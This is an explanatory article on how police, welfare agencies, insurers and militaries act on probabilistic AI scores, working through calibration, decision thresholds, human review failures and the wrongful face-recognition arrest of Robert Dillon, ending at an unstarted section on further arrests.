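# How institutions turn probabilistic AI outputs into arrests, denials and strikes

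## Scores, thresholds and the steps that lead to an action

Police forces, welfare agencies, health insurers and armies use artificial intelligence to sort people and things into categories, such as the man in the surveillance video, the child at risk, the false claim or the military target. The software usually produces a score that shows how strongly a case fits the category. The institution's response is usually all or nothing. Officers arrest a man or leave him alone, an insurer pays for a treatment or refuses, and a crew fires a missile or holds it. These categorical actions cannot reflect the doubt in a score. Institutions commonly require a human reviewer to check or approve the software's output before it takes effect. How much the reviewer can do depends a good deal on what the score originally meant and what happened to it before the reviewer saw it.

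### Similarity, risk and probability

Face recognition produces similarity scores. According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the software finds the face in a photo, reduces it to a string of numbers (the template), and then measures how close two templates are to each other. Each developer picks a scale. Many use 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, but some use 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3, and some design the scale so that nearly all scores fall at one end or the other. A score of 93 from one product therefore has no fixed equivalent in another, and it isn't the probability that the two photos show the same person. The National Academies also reject the phrase "percentage match". Low scores can mislead too, because a blurred photo of the right man can score as low as a sharp photo of a stranger.

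In one of their examples, testers added a photo of one of two adult sisters to a database of 12 million photos of unrelated people, then searched it with a photo of the other. Every algorithm tested ranked the sister as the closest face. That ranking was correct as a measure of likeness, but the probability that the two photos showed the same woman was zero.

A risk score concerns a future event, and it is often a rank. COMPAS, a program that US courts, prisons and probation offices use to assess offenders, reports its results in deciles. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), from its developer Northpointe, explains that a 4 puts a man above about 30% of a comparison group and below about 60% of it. The decile does not show how many people with a 4 go on to reoffend. Northpointe also warns that if the comparison group consists of highly violent offenders, a low decile for violence need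 not mean a low risk of violence. The deciles also have verbal labels, which differ between scales. A 5 is "Medium" on the scale for violent reoffending but "Highly Probable" on the scale for substance abuse, which describes a person's needs and does not forecast crime. The substance abuse scale gives that same label to every decile from 5 to 10, so it covers roughly 60% of the comparison group.

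Some risk scores start as probabilities. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It therefore predicts a court order, which is related to abuse but not the same thing. Staff see a whole number from 1 to 20. Even a score of 20 leaves removal far from certain. The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that researchers applied the first version to past cases and found that about half of the highest-risk children whose cases staff had investigated had gone into foster care within two years.

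A calibrated probability is more demanding than either of these. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, give the standard definition. Write *p*(*x*) for the prediction in case *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the thing is true or comes about and 0 if not. The predictions are calibrated if, for every value *v* that they take,

E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v*.

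If rain forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. In an example from *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025), a paper on software that flags faulty code, a well-calibrated model that makes ten predictions at 0.9 should get nine of them right.

If police arrested people on perfectly calibrated scores of 0.9, one arrest in ten would be of the wrong person, and police could not tell which from the score. Calibration is a property of a whole set of cases, and Gopalan and Hu describe some consequences of this. Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day, because each figure is an average over a different collection of days. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is also calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. A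 medical model can be calibrated over all patients but badly off for a small group with an unusual history.

A score can also rank cases well and still be a poor estimate of probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated at a 50% chance or better of solving. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine problems, a rate of 0.103. A guess of 0.5 on every problem would have produced a smaller squared error. Yet solved problems had higher scores than unsolved ones in about 71% of comparisons. The model solved four of the 17 problems with scores of at least 0.75 and five of the other 70. The scores could have helped someone decide which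 problems to try first, but they greatly overstated the chance of success. The study covered one model in one field and included no scores below 0.5, but other research has also found overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones, so no single discount would correct their scores.

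An institution that has a calibrated probability can set its threshold for acting by weighing the harm of a false positive against the harm of a false negative. If it has only a rank or a similarity score, it first has to find out how often cases at each level are true positives.

### Seven steps

Institutions tend to take the same seven steps from a score to an arrest, a denial or a strike, though some merge or skip a few.

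1. The system gives a score. Whatever the input lacked is missing from here on: detail that a blurred photo does not hold, or family circumstances that never entered a county's records. Whoever runs the system can stop the process by refusing poor input. Allegheny County does this when it holds nothing about a family beyond facts such as age and address. Operators of face recognition could do the same with bad photos, but the National Academies report that they usually configure their systems to accept them.

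2. A threshold or a ranking selects cases. A threshold is the value above which the institution treats a case differently, and it erases distance: with a threshold of 0.5, a case at 0.51 and a case at 0.99 get the same label. A ranking hides something else, namely whether anything on the list is any good. Criminal investigators usually search without a threshold, so the software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces, even when the person they want is not in the database. Selection can also merge people. If one child in an Allegheny report scores 12 and another 16, staff see only the 16. The person who could stop a case at this step is whoever sets up the system, perhaps years before the case arises. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security, U.S. Department of Justice and White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in their *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), advise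 police to set a minimum similarity score, which at least allows a search to come back empty.

3. Someone relays the result in words. The length of the list, the scores of the other candidates and the quality of the photo all drop out easily in an email. Robert Dillon, who is suing over his arrest in Florida, alleges in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that one officer passed a search result to another as "a 93% match on facial features". The sender can hold back a weak result or attach the doubt to it. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires its staff to attach a statement to every result they pass on: the result is an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

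4. A reviewer checks it. (In a face search, a first check may come before the relay.) The reviewer can reject the result, given the time and the authority. But a reviewer who sees only the machine's output has nothing to test it against. What helps is independent evidence, meaning evidence whose errors do not depend on the machine's errors. A suspect's phone records would qualify. A second look at the same blurred photo would not.

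5. An official authorises the action. A judge signs a warrant, a commander approves a strike, a manager signs off a refusal. Officials at this step mostly work from a file that someone else wrote, so a doubt that dropped out at the relay is now invisible to them. They can refuse, or ask for more.

6. Someone carries it out. A deputy with a warrant or a clerk who stops a payment may know the order and little else. Either could halt if the facts in front of them plainly contradicted it, but they would be going against an authorised decision with less information than anyone before them.

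7. The person affected may appeal. To do so, that person has to be alive, to know that there was a decision, and to have some idea of its grounds, which may or may not include the fact that a score played a part. A court or an agency can then reverse the decision. Unless the appeal suspends the action, though, it comes too late to prevent it.

### What a reversal can undo

An action is irreversible if its main harm remains even after the institution withdraws the decision. Death and injury are the extreme cases. Discovering an error can't help someone a missile has already killed, so every safeguard against a mistaken strike has to work before the launch.

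Many other actions cause harm that a reversal cannot fully undo. A prisoner released by a court has still lost weeks in jail, and an insurer may approve a treatment too late for it to work. Dillon alleges that his mugshot stayed online after prosecutors dropped the charges. An appeal limits these harms, especially if it is fast.

Institutions can easily reverse some decisions. A phone that fails to recognise its owner can still be unlocked with a PIN, and an agency that holds up a claim can release it the next morning. In such cases, it can be sensible to let the system's output stand and rely on complaints to find the errors.

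How reversible a decision is depends on the person affected and the length of the delay as much as on the type of action. A stopped benefit is easy to restore within a day, but after six months the family may have been evicted, and back payment does not undo that. An institution that calls a decision reversible is therefore assuming that its appeals work quickly enough to prevent lasting harm.

### How a review fails

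Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without a check that could have changed the result. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to fix a review.

Bias and rubber-stamping can occur separately. Suppose a police reviewer spends an hour on two photos that the software has scored as very similar. The reviewer notices a scar in only one of them, decides that the light must have hidden it in the other, and confirms the match. This reviewer worked hard but was still biased. Now suppose a claims reviewer thoroughly distrusts the software but has a minute for each file and no access to the medical records. This reviewer is not biased, but rubber-stamps the refusals because there is no way to do anything else.

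Automation bias and lack of time can both occur in the same office, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. To reduce automation bias, the Department of Homeland Security, Department of Justice and White House science office advise police agencies to weigh the benefits and risks of showing similarity scores to users at all. Hiding the score would not give the claims reviewer more time. The police reviewer already had an hour, and a second might not have helped.

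Careful people also make mistakes, even when they have plenty of time. The National Academies describe a 2017 test in which participants had three months to judge 20 pairs of face photos. Only 7 of 57 forensic examiners, the specialists who testify in court, got all 20 right.

A biased approval, one given without real review and an honest mistake all look the same on a form, because each is recorded as a signature. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as case records, audits or experiments. Case records, including court files and investigation reports, can show who knew what at each step. But they come to light mostly because something went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate, and a complaint like Dillon's gives only one side's account. Auditors can count errors across large numbers of decisions, as far as the institution's own records allow. Experiments are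 the best way to establish that a machine's output caused a mistake, because the researchers know the right answer and control who sees the output. However, participants with nothing at stake may behave differently from an officer or a nurse on shift.

A common field measure of how staff use machine recommendations is the override rate, the share that reviewers reject or change. In Allegheny County, a high enough score made investigation the default, but staff could depart from it. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61% of these cases between December 2016 and November 2018, which means they overrode it in 39%. These figures don't show whether staff overrode the right cases or how closely anyone looked at the other 61%.

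## What calculation shows about thresholds and repeated checks

Whether staff should override a recommendation in a given case depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. These examples combine the two with simple arithmetic. The values for harm are illustrative, because there is no agreed way to put a number on the harm of a night in jail.

### The threshold for acting

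Suppose police must either arrest a suspect or leave him alone, and *p* is the probability that he is the culprit. An arrest does harm if he is innocent, which has probability 1 − *p*. Call that harm C_wrong. Leaving him alone does harm if he is guilty, and C_missed is the size of that harm. Over many such cases, an arrest loses (1 − *p*) × C_wrong on average, and leaving the suspect alone loses *p* × C_missed. Arrest is therefore the better choice when

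(1 − *p*) × C_wrong < *p* × C_missed,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

If a wrong arrest is ten times as bad as a missed culprit, the two errors have weights of 10 and 1, and the threshold for arrest is 10/11, or about 0.91. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 100 and 10 give the same threshold.

A man whom police wrongly leave alone may attack someone else, and a child whom nobody visits may die. If missing such a case is ten times as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold drops to 1/11, or 0.09, and it is right to act even though most actions will turn out to be unnecessary. That threshold could be sensible for a social worker's visit but not for taking a child into care, where a mistake does far more harm. The same score can therefore need a different threshold for each action that might follow.

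The formula needs a calibrated probability, not a similarity score or a decile. A police force may set C_wrong too low because the harm of a wrong arrest falls mainly on the person arrested. The harm can also vary between people, since a stopped payment does more damage to a family without savings. If detectives stop looking once they have made an arrest, a wrong arrest also leaves the culprit free, which raises C_wrong.

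### Acting now or inquiring first

The formula allows only two choices, but police can usually make some inquiries before they decide. Suppose the losses are still 10 and 1, and *p* is 0.95. This is above the threshold, so arrest has a lower expected loss (0.05 × 10 = 0.5) than doing nothing (0.95 × 1 = 0.95). But if an inquiry would settle the matter for a loss of 0.1, including the loss from delay, its expected loss would be a fifth of that from an immediate arrest.

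With these numbers, inquiry is the best option when the probability of guilt is between 0.10 and 0.99. Above 0.99, the risk to an innocent person is too small to justify an inquiry, and below 0.10, the suspect is too unlikely to be guilty. Having the option of a low-effort check raises the threshold for immediate arrest from 0.91 to 0.99.

The inquiry is so valuable because a wrong action is irreversible. If an appeal could quickly undo 90% of the harm, C_wrong would fall from 10 to 1. Acting at once would then lose only 0.05, less than the cost of the inquiry, so it would be better to act first and correct mistakes afterwards.

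Few inquiries settle a matter completely. Suppose this one never clears a guilty person but clears only a share *d* of the innocent ones. The expected loss becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − *d*), so the inquiry is worth having if it clears more than one innocent suspect in five. A rubber-stamp review clears no one, so *d* is zero and the loss is 0.6. This is worse than no review because the review itself adds 0.1 to the loss.

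The loss from delay can also be much greater than 0.1. A suspect may flee, and an air-defence crew that waits may be hit. In the example, acting immediately becomes the better choice once the total loss from an inquiry exceeds 0.5, even if the inquiry would always give the right answer. The crew may also depend on one system both to identify the target and to estimate the time left. A single fault can then make the target look hostile and the time left look too short for an inquiry.

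### One face against 38.5 million

The calculations so far have taken *p* as given. For a face search, the size of the database and the error rates of the software give a rough value. Florida police use a database called FACES, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* in Robert Dillon's lawsuit.

The software's false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. To set a threshold, testers choose a false-match rate, compare many photos of different people, and find the score that only that share of comparisons exceeds. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* for four commercial algorithms, using passport-style photos of 2,091 people and false-match rates from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

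If each innocent person's image has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a search of 38.5 million images will return about 38.5 innocent candidates on average. If there is a 70% chance that the culprit is in the database, and a 90% chance that the software finds him when he is, the expected number of culprits on the list is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The culprit then makes up about 1.6% of the expected candidates, or 0.63 / (0.63 + 38.5).

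| False-match rate | Innocent candidates expected | Culprit's share of expected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.85 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.385 | 62% |
| 1 in 5 billion | 0.008 | 99% |

Even at one in 100 million, the average candidate's probability of being the culprit is well below the 0.91 needed for an arrest. The probability is higher when a search returns only one face, but it is still only about 0.82 if false matches occur independently.

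Independent evidence can raise the culprit's share of the candidates as much as a better algorithm can. Suppose phone records show who was near the crime scene, and they rule out 99 of every 100 innocent candidates but never the culprit. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the expected number of innocent candidates falls from 38.5 to 0.385, and the culprit's share rises from 1.6% to 62%. A threshold strict enough to cut the false-match rate a hundredfold would have the same effect if it didn't lower the hit rate.

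The table keeps the chance of finding the culprit at 0.9 in every row, but in practice a stricter threshold would probably miss more true matches. The strangers who pass a stricter threshold are also harder for a human reviewer to reject, as Edakoth and colleagues found. Other assumptions are also doubtful. A database may hold several photos of one man, so 38 false matches can mean fewer than 38 people. Relatives and lookalikes produce false matches in clusters. The 0.7 is a guess, and it would be too high for a crime committed by a visitor from abroad.

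Very low false-match rates are also hard to measure. One photo each of 2,091 people gives about 2.2 million pairs, in which we would expect about two false matches if the rate were one in a million. In slides for a 2025 NIST conference, the face-recognition company ROC argued for testing one-to-one comparison at false-match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, but acknowledged that this would take a lot of data.

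The calculation changes when investigators search without a threshold, as they usually do. Suppose the software always ranks the culprit first if he is in the database. He is there with probability 0.7, so the top candidate is the wrong person in 30% of searches, and better ranking cannot reduce that share.

Investigators can sometimes get a clue about whether the person in the search photo is in the database. If the database holds several photos of the top candidate and he is the right person, his other photos should also rank near the top. This check can't be used if he has only one photo on file. In tests with good photos, where the right person was enrolled for half the searches, *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) found that when the top two images showed the same person, the right person was in the database about 85% of the time. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment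 in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that this kind of agreement is a better guide than a score threshold.

### What NIST measures, and what a poor photo changes

The best public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms on photos that developers have never seen. NIST reports two rates for database searches. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone above the threshold. Each search makes many comparisons, so at the same threshold this second rate is far higher than the false-match rate for a single comparison.

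For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), NIST searched a database of 12 million people with good portrait photos. The most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. When NIST raised the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned a match, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people who were in it. Software has improved since then. Edakoth and colleagues put the miss rate of modern systems below 1%, at false positive rates below one in a million, on photos typical of government use. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, says its newest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors on border photos in NIST's test than its 2025 entry.

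The last row of the table comes from this work. Grother and colleagues calculated that one false alarm in every 400 searches of 12 million people corresponds to a false-match rate of about one in 5 billion comparisons. At that rate, the Florida example would produce an innocent candidate about once in 130 searches. So even in a huge database, a candidate found with a sharp photo, a leading algorithm and a strict threshold would probably be the right person.

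Police often have none of the three. Accuracy in NIST's own tests drops quickly when the photos aren't studio portraits. Even the more accurate algorithms in its 2021 report often had error rates above 20% on photos from kiosks, where people look down or stand partly out of the frame. Bhatta and Pangelinan (2023) found in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* that blur or low resolution in the search photo can significantly increase false positives, and warned that accuracy could collapse on images of surveillance-camera quality. False positive rates can also differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or even 100, according to NIST findings summarised in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024).

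In the third row of the table, the culprit's share is 62%. If a blurred photo cut the chance of finding him from 0.9 to 0.5 and raised the false-match rate tenfold, the expected number of culprits would fall to 0.35, the expected number of innocent candidates would rise to 3.85, and the culprit's share would drop to 8%. The assumed changes in accuracy are guesses, and newer algorithms may handle blur better than older ones. But a police force is also guessing when it applies an error rate from good portraits to a still from a shop camera, and its guess makes an arrest easier to justify.

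### Why a line-up can repeat the search

Detectives who have a candidate often show a witness the candidate's photo in a line-up with photos of "fillers", people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the candidate, this looks like a second source of evidence. Its strength depends on how often witnesses pick a culprit compared with how often they pick an innocent suspect.

Suppose the evidence so far gives a 20% probability that the candidate is guilty. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and a randomly chosen innocent one 10% of the time. Out of 100 such line-ups, 20 contain the culprit, and the witness picks him in 12. The other 80 contain an innocent suspect, and the witness picks him in 8. So 12 of the 20 picks are correct, and a pick raises the probability from 20% to 60%.

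When a face search picks an innocent suspect, though, it picks someone who looks like the culprit rather than someone at random. If witnesses pick such a lookalike 50% of the time, they make 40 wrong picks in the 80 line-ups with an innocent suspect, against the same 12 correct ones. The probability that a picked suspect is the culprit rises only to 12/52, or 23%. A witness who picks the lookalike may be honest and have a good memory, but is responding to the same resemblance that produced the software's false match.

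The choice of fillers for the line-up can make this worse. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* argues that the software picks a candidate who resembles the culprit, and police then pick fillers who resemble the candidate. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) ran a line-up experiment with 104 people recruited at the University of Notre Dame. Each participant learned a man's face by sorting photos of him from photos of others, took a minute's break and then looked at six line-up photos one at a time. When the line-up contained the man, participants picked him 54.9% of the time. In other line-ups, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger that face-recognition software could find in a collection of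 mugshots. Participants picked the stranger 8.2% of the time when he came from a collection of 500 images, 8.7% with 5,000 and 20.2% with 24,000.

Given these figures, a pick would raise suspicion from 20% to about 63% with the smallest collection but only to about 40% with the largest. Participants who picked someone were also more confident with the largest collection than with the middle one, although every such pick was wrong.

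The 50% in the earlier example remains an assumption. The experiment's largest collection was tiny compared with police databases, and the rate barely changed between 500 and 5,000 images, so the trend can't simply be extended to 38.5 million. The study used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and different participants saw the true suspect and the lookalike from the largest collection. Participants also had time to study clear photos, unlike a frightened witness. But the effect is in the direction the theory predicts, and real databases contain many more lookalikes for the software to choose from.

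A line-up is much more useful for catching an error that has nothing to do with the suspect's face, such as a false fingerprint match. Slides hosted by Courthouse Libraries BC give the example of Brandon Mayfield, an American whom investigators wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint that belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. There was no reason to expect the two men to look alike, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have had a fair chance of clearing Mayfield.

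Police can also make a line-up worthless as evidence by telling the witness whom they suspect. Garvie (2023), writing for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes New York detectives who texted an eyewitness the "possible match" in an investigation of stolen socks. If prompting makes witnesses as likely to accept an innocent suspect as a guilty one, their agreement does not change the probability that the suspect is guilty.

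The starting probability also matters. If the search left a candidate at 1.6%, a witness's line-up pick that is only slightly more likely for a culprit than for a lookalike raises the probability to about 1.9%. Argueta and colleagues cite psychologists' guidelines that call for evidence against a suspect before police put him in a line-up, and Indiana now requires other evidence before a line-up that follows a face search. If such evidence has already raised the probability to 80%, the same pick raises it to 83%, so nearly all of the increase from 1.6% comes from the other evidence.

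### How one error becomes several sources

A judge or commander seldom sees the numbers behind these calculations, and more often sees a word such as "match" in the file. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother show how much such a word can leave out. Four algorithms compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gave a score of 0.4118, a strong match because fewer than one in 2 million comparisons between strangers would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 gave a higher score, 0.562, but this counted as a failed match because about one in 500 comparisons between strangers would score that high on that algorithm.

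Even the phrase "strong match" omits the number of comparisons, so an official who hears only the phrase cannot tell whether police compared two photos or searched 38.5 million. If two strangers' photos match that strongly less than once in 2 million comparisons, a single comparison is very unlikely to produce a false match, but a search of 38.5 million could produce up to 19.

A label also hides differences between cases. Suppose police label two suspects as matches, and the probabilities that the matches are correct are 0.97 and 0.55. Count a wrongful arrest as a loss of 10 and a failure to arrest the right person as a loss of 1. An official who knows the probabilities should arrest only the first suspect, for a total expected loss of 0.85. An official who knows only that matches are right 76% of the time should arrest neither, and the expected loss rises to 1.52. One who treats "match"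 as certain arrests both, and the expected loss is 4.8. Inquiring into both cases, at a loss of 0.1 each, would have brought the total to 0.2, less than any of these. The label is therefore most harmful when officials take it to mean that they need not inquire.

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* (1992), explained how a series of sensible people can follow an early mistake. They called this an informational cascade. In a simple version, officials decide one after another whether a suspect is guilty, starting from even odds. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier decisions, but not the clues behind them. An official whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

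If the first two officials both decide that the suspect is guilty, the third can infer that both had clues pointing to guilt. Even if the third's own clue points to innocence, it cancels only one of theirs, so guilt still looks more likely and the third agrees. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have agreed whatever their own clue was. From then on everyone agrees, and a file with ten signatures reflects only two clues. The group ends up agreeing on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A majority vote of 11 officials who had not seen one another's decisions would be wrong about 8% of the time.

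The officials in this model correctly allow for the chance that later signers copied earlier ones, so an official with no clue of their own would put the probability of guilt at only 84%, however many people had signed. Real officials may instead count every signature as a new source. For example, an analyst, a detective and a witness might all say that the earlier suspect, who starts with a 20% probability of guilt, looks like the man in the video. A judge who treats these as three independent identifications, each six times as likely for a guilty man as for an innocent one, would calculate a probability of 98%. If all three were judging a lookalike, with the 60% and 50% rates from before, the correct probability is about 30%. If the analyst and the detective merely passed on the search result, it is 23%.

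Among other things, the model leaves out that real officials can read reasons as well as decisions, and that some have much better evidence than others. A detective who confirms that the suspect was at work 300 miles away can stop a cascade alone, because that clue outweighs all the earlier ones. But this works only if the detective looks for the alibi and puts it in the file. It also helps if each person in the chain records what they checked themselves and what they took from someone else, since a judge can then see when three people who agree all relied on the same blurred photo.

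## Case records of arrests after a face-recognition search

On 26 August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charge two months later, and Dillon is suing. His *First Amended Complaint* of July 2026, which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped write, covers the case from the first photograph to the dropped charge, more of the steps than most public records do.

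Everything in the complaint is an allegation. Some allegations quote police notes or the warrant. Others are made "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but have not confirmed.

### From a phone photo to a jail cell

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a girl under 12 told police in Jacksonville Beach that a man in a restaurant had repeatedly asked her to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage and attached two photos of it to his report, apparently taken by pointing his phone at the computer screen. Both photos are low-resolution and show the man's face turned to one side and partly in shadow.

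Dillon's lawyers believe that police later searched with these photos or others just as poor. A photo of a screen adds glare and distorted colour to an image that already lacks detail. If the lawyers are right, the loss of quality was avoidable, because the lead investigator had the footage and could have exported a frame.

Police also had better leads than the man's face. The restaurant's manager told the investigator that the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. He had not ordered at the counter, which suggests that he had used the app or the website and left a phone number, email address or payment record. The lawyers believe nobody asked McDonald's for any of this. The investigator searched booking photos and the county's sex offender registry without success, and on 27 November he sent other agencies a bulletin with pictures of the man.

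A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email on 15 December. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant had put the photos through a face-recognition program, and they "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers blame the sergeant for this phrase, but they quote it from the investigator's notes, and they allege only on belief that the email carried no warning. Either the sergeant, when writing the email, or the investigator, when summarising it, could have left out the uncertainty. There is no sign that the investigator asked how many other faces the search had returned or how they had scored.

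He phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon told him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and that he was willing to talk to the police in Fort Myers. As Dillon remembers it, the officer answered, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon then phoned his local police, who thought the officer's call had been a hoax, and the Jacksonville Beach police, where the person who answered thought it was a scam. The lawyers allege that the investigator never put the conversation in the case file.

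By the end of that call, the investigator had enough to doubt the result. A man who lives 300 miles from a burger restaurant is very unlikely to be one of its regulars, and no fault in the photo could account for the distance. The scar alone might not have settled the question, since a blurred photo could hide it. The investigator had learned both facts himself, independently of the software.

On 10 January 2024, another officer took a line-up of six photos to the restaurant and showed them to the manager, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been busy on the night of the offence and had not followed what happened between the man and the girl. That makes her a poor witness to it, but this matters less here because the officer asked whether she recognised a customer she had seen several times. The bigger weakness was that the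 software had already selected Dillon because he looked like the man on the video. Police never showed any photos to the girl, who had spoken to the man.

The investigator had also asked for records from licence-plate readers, which are cameras that log passing cars. An analyst searched for Dillon's two vehicles over the three days around the incident and found no record of either in the county. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty man could have come in another car or missed the cameras. Suppose the readers would have recorded one of Dillon's vehicles half the time if he were guilty. Finding no record would then halve the odds of guilt, so a suspect with a 23% chance of being guilty, as in the earlier example of a line-up with a lookalike, would drop to 13%. Still, this evidence pointed away from Dillon and did not depend on anyone's face. The investigator's search of local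 records also found no earlier contact between Dillon and the Jacksonville Beach police.

The case file then has no entries from 19 January to 31 July. The police took no action for six months against a man they suspected of trying to abduct a child, so they could not claim that urgency kept them from asking for phone, bank or restaurant records.

On 31 July, the investigator sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, which handles prosecutions, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. The application repeated the 93% figure and added that the manager had picked the same man the software had. It did not mention:

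- that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, or that the suspect was a regular customer;
- the negative licence-plate search;
- Dillon's denial and his scar;
- the poor quality of the photos;
- the department's own rule that search results are "strictly investigative leads";
- that the manager had been busy with other work during the incident.

It also described the line-up as sequential, although the manager had seen all six photos side by side.

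The judge had only this application, in which a high number and a witness who was certain seemed to confirm each other. A sceptical judge could have asked where the suspect lived or how many other people the search had returned. Dillon's lawyers argue that no reasonable judge would have signed a complete application. That is for the court to decide, but the missing facts were the ones most likely to prompt a refusal.

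The deputy who came to the house on 26 August wore a body camera. When Dillon's wife said he had never been up there, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. The State Attorney's Office dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. The complaint gives 69 days, which does not match its own dates. It took Dillon nearly a year to have the arrest removed from his record.

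### Who should have stopped it

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs FACES, the search system that agencies across Florida share, and Dillon's first complaint named the sheriff as a defendant. Hipos and Yu's *Man sues law enforcement* (ABC News, 2026) reports the office's statement rejecting the claim. The office said its training makes clear that the software is only an investigative tool and that results "are never 'matches'". It said an officer must find probable cause, the grounds that US law requires for an arrest, by independent means. It also said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause in a search result, and that liability rested "solely" with whoever did so. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* adds that the office, which called the case "a people problem", had an agreement requiring Jacksonville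 Beach to send officers for training before they used the system.

The agreement is evidence against the allegation that nobody trained the officers. But it does not show that this investigator took the course, and he had not run the search himself. In June, the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) stated that the sergeant used FACES. The amended complaint in July dropped both that statement and the Pinellas sheriff, which made the dispute over Pinellas less important. It does not identify the system that produced the 93, and until someone does, outsiders cannot find out what 93 means on that system's scale.

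The other agencies also placed responsibility elsewhere. The Jacksonville Beach police said that the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant had run the search, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face-recognition hit as probable cause. The arresting deputy had already pointed to Jacksonville. Each was partly right, since someone else could have stopped the arrest. But when every reviewer can rely on another, perhaps no one feels obliged to check.

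Jacksonville Beach's policy forbids officers to act "solely" on a search result and requires the department's "own identity determination", but doesn't explain what would count as one. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could easily think a line-up was enough, and that this officer did. If so, he may have broken no rule. Requiring evidence beyond the search result will not prevent this kind of error unless that evidence must be independent of the search. Detroit and Indiana have since barred arrests based only on a search and a line-up.

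The same sheriff's office in Jacksonville was involved in two other disputed searches. In 2015, an analyst there sent detectives Willie Allen Lynch's photo and criminal history, identifying him as the likely seller in a $50 crack cocaine case, although the software had given the match low confidence. She testified at his trial that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and the detectives conceded that they had never received the other candidates' photos. Lynch has maintained that the software picked the wrong man.

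Jalil Richardson was arrested in March 2026, 17 months after prosecutors had dropped the case against Dillon. Dillon's lawyers allege that the office ran a face-recognition search for a car thief, described Richardson as an "85% match", showed the victim a line-up, and did no further investigation. Richardson had been at work 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and a call to his employer could have cleared him. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

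### Four more arrests

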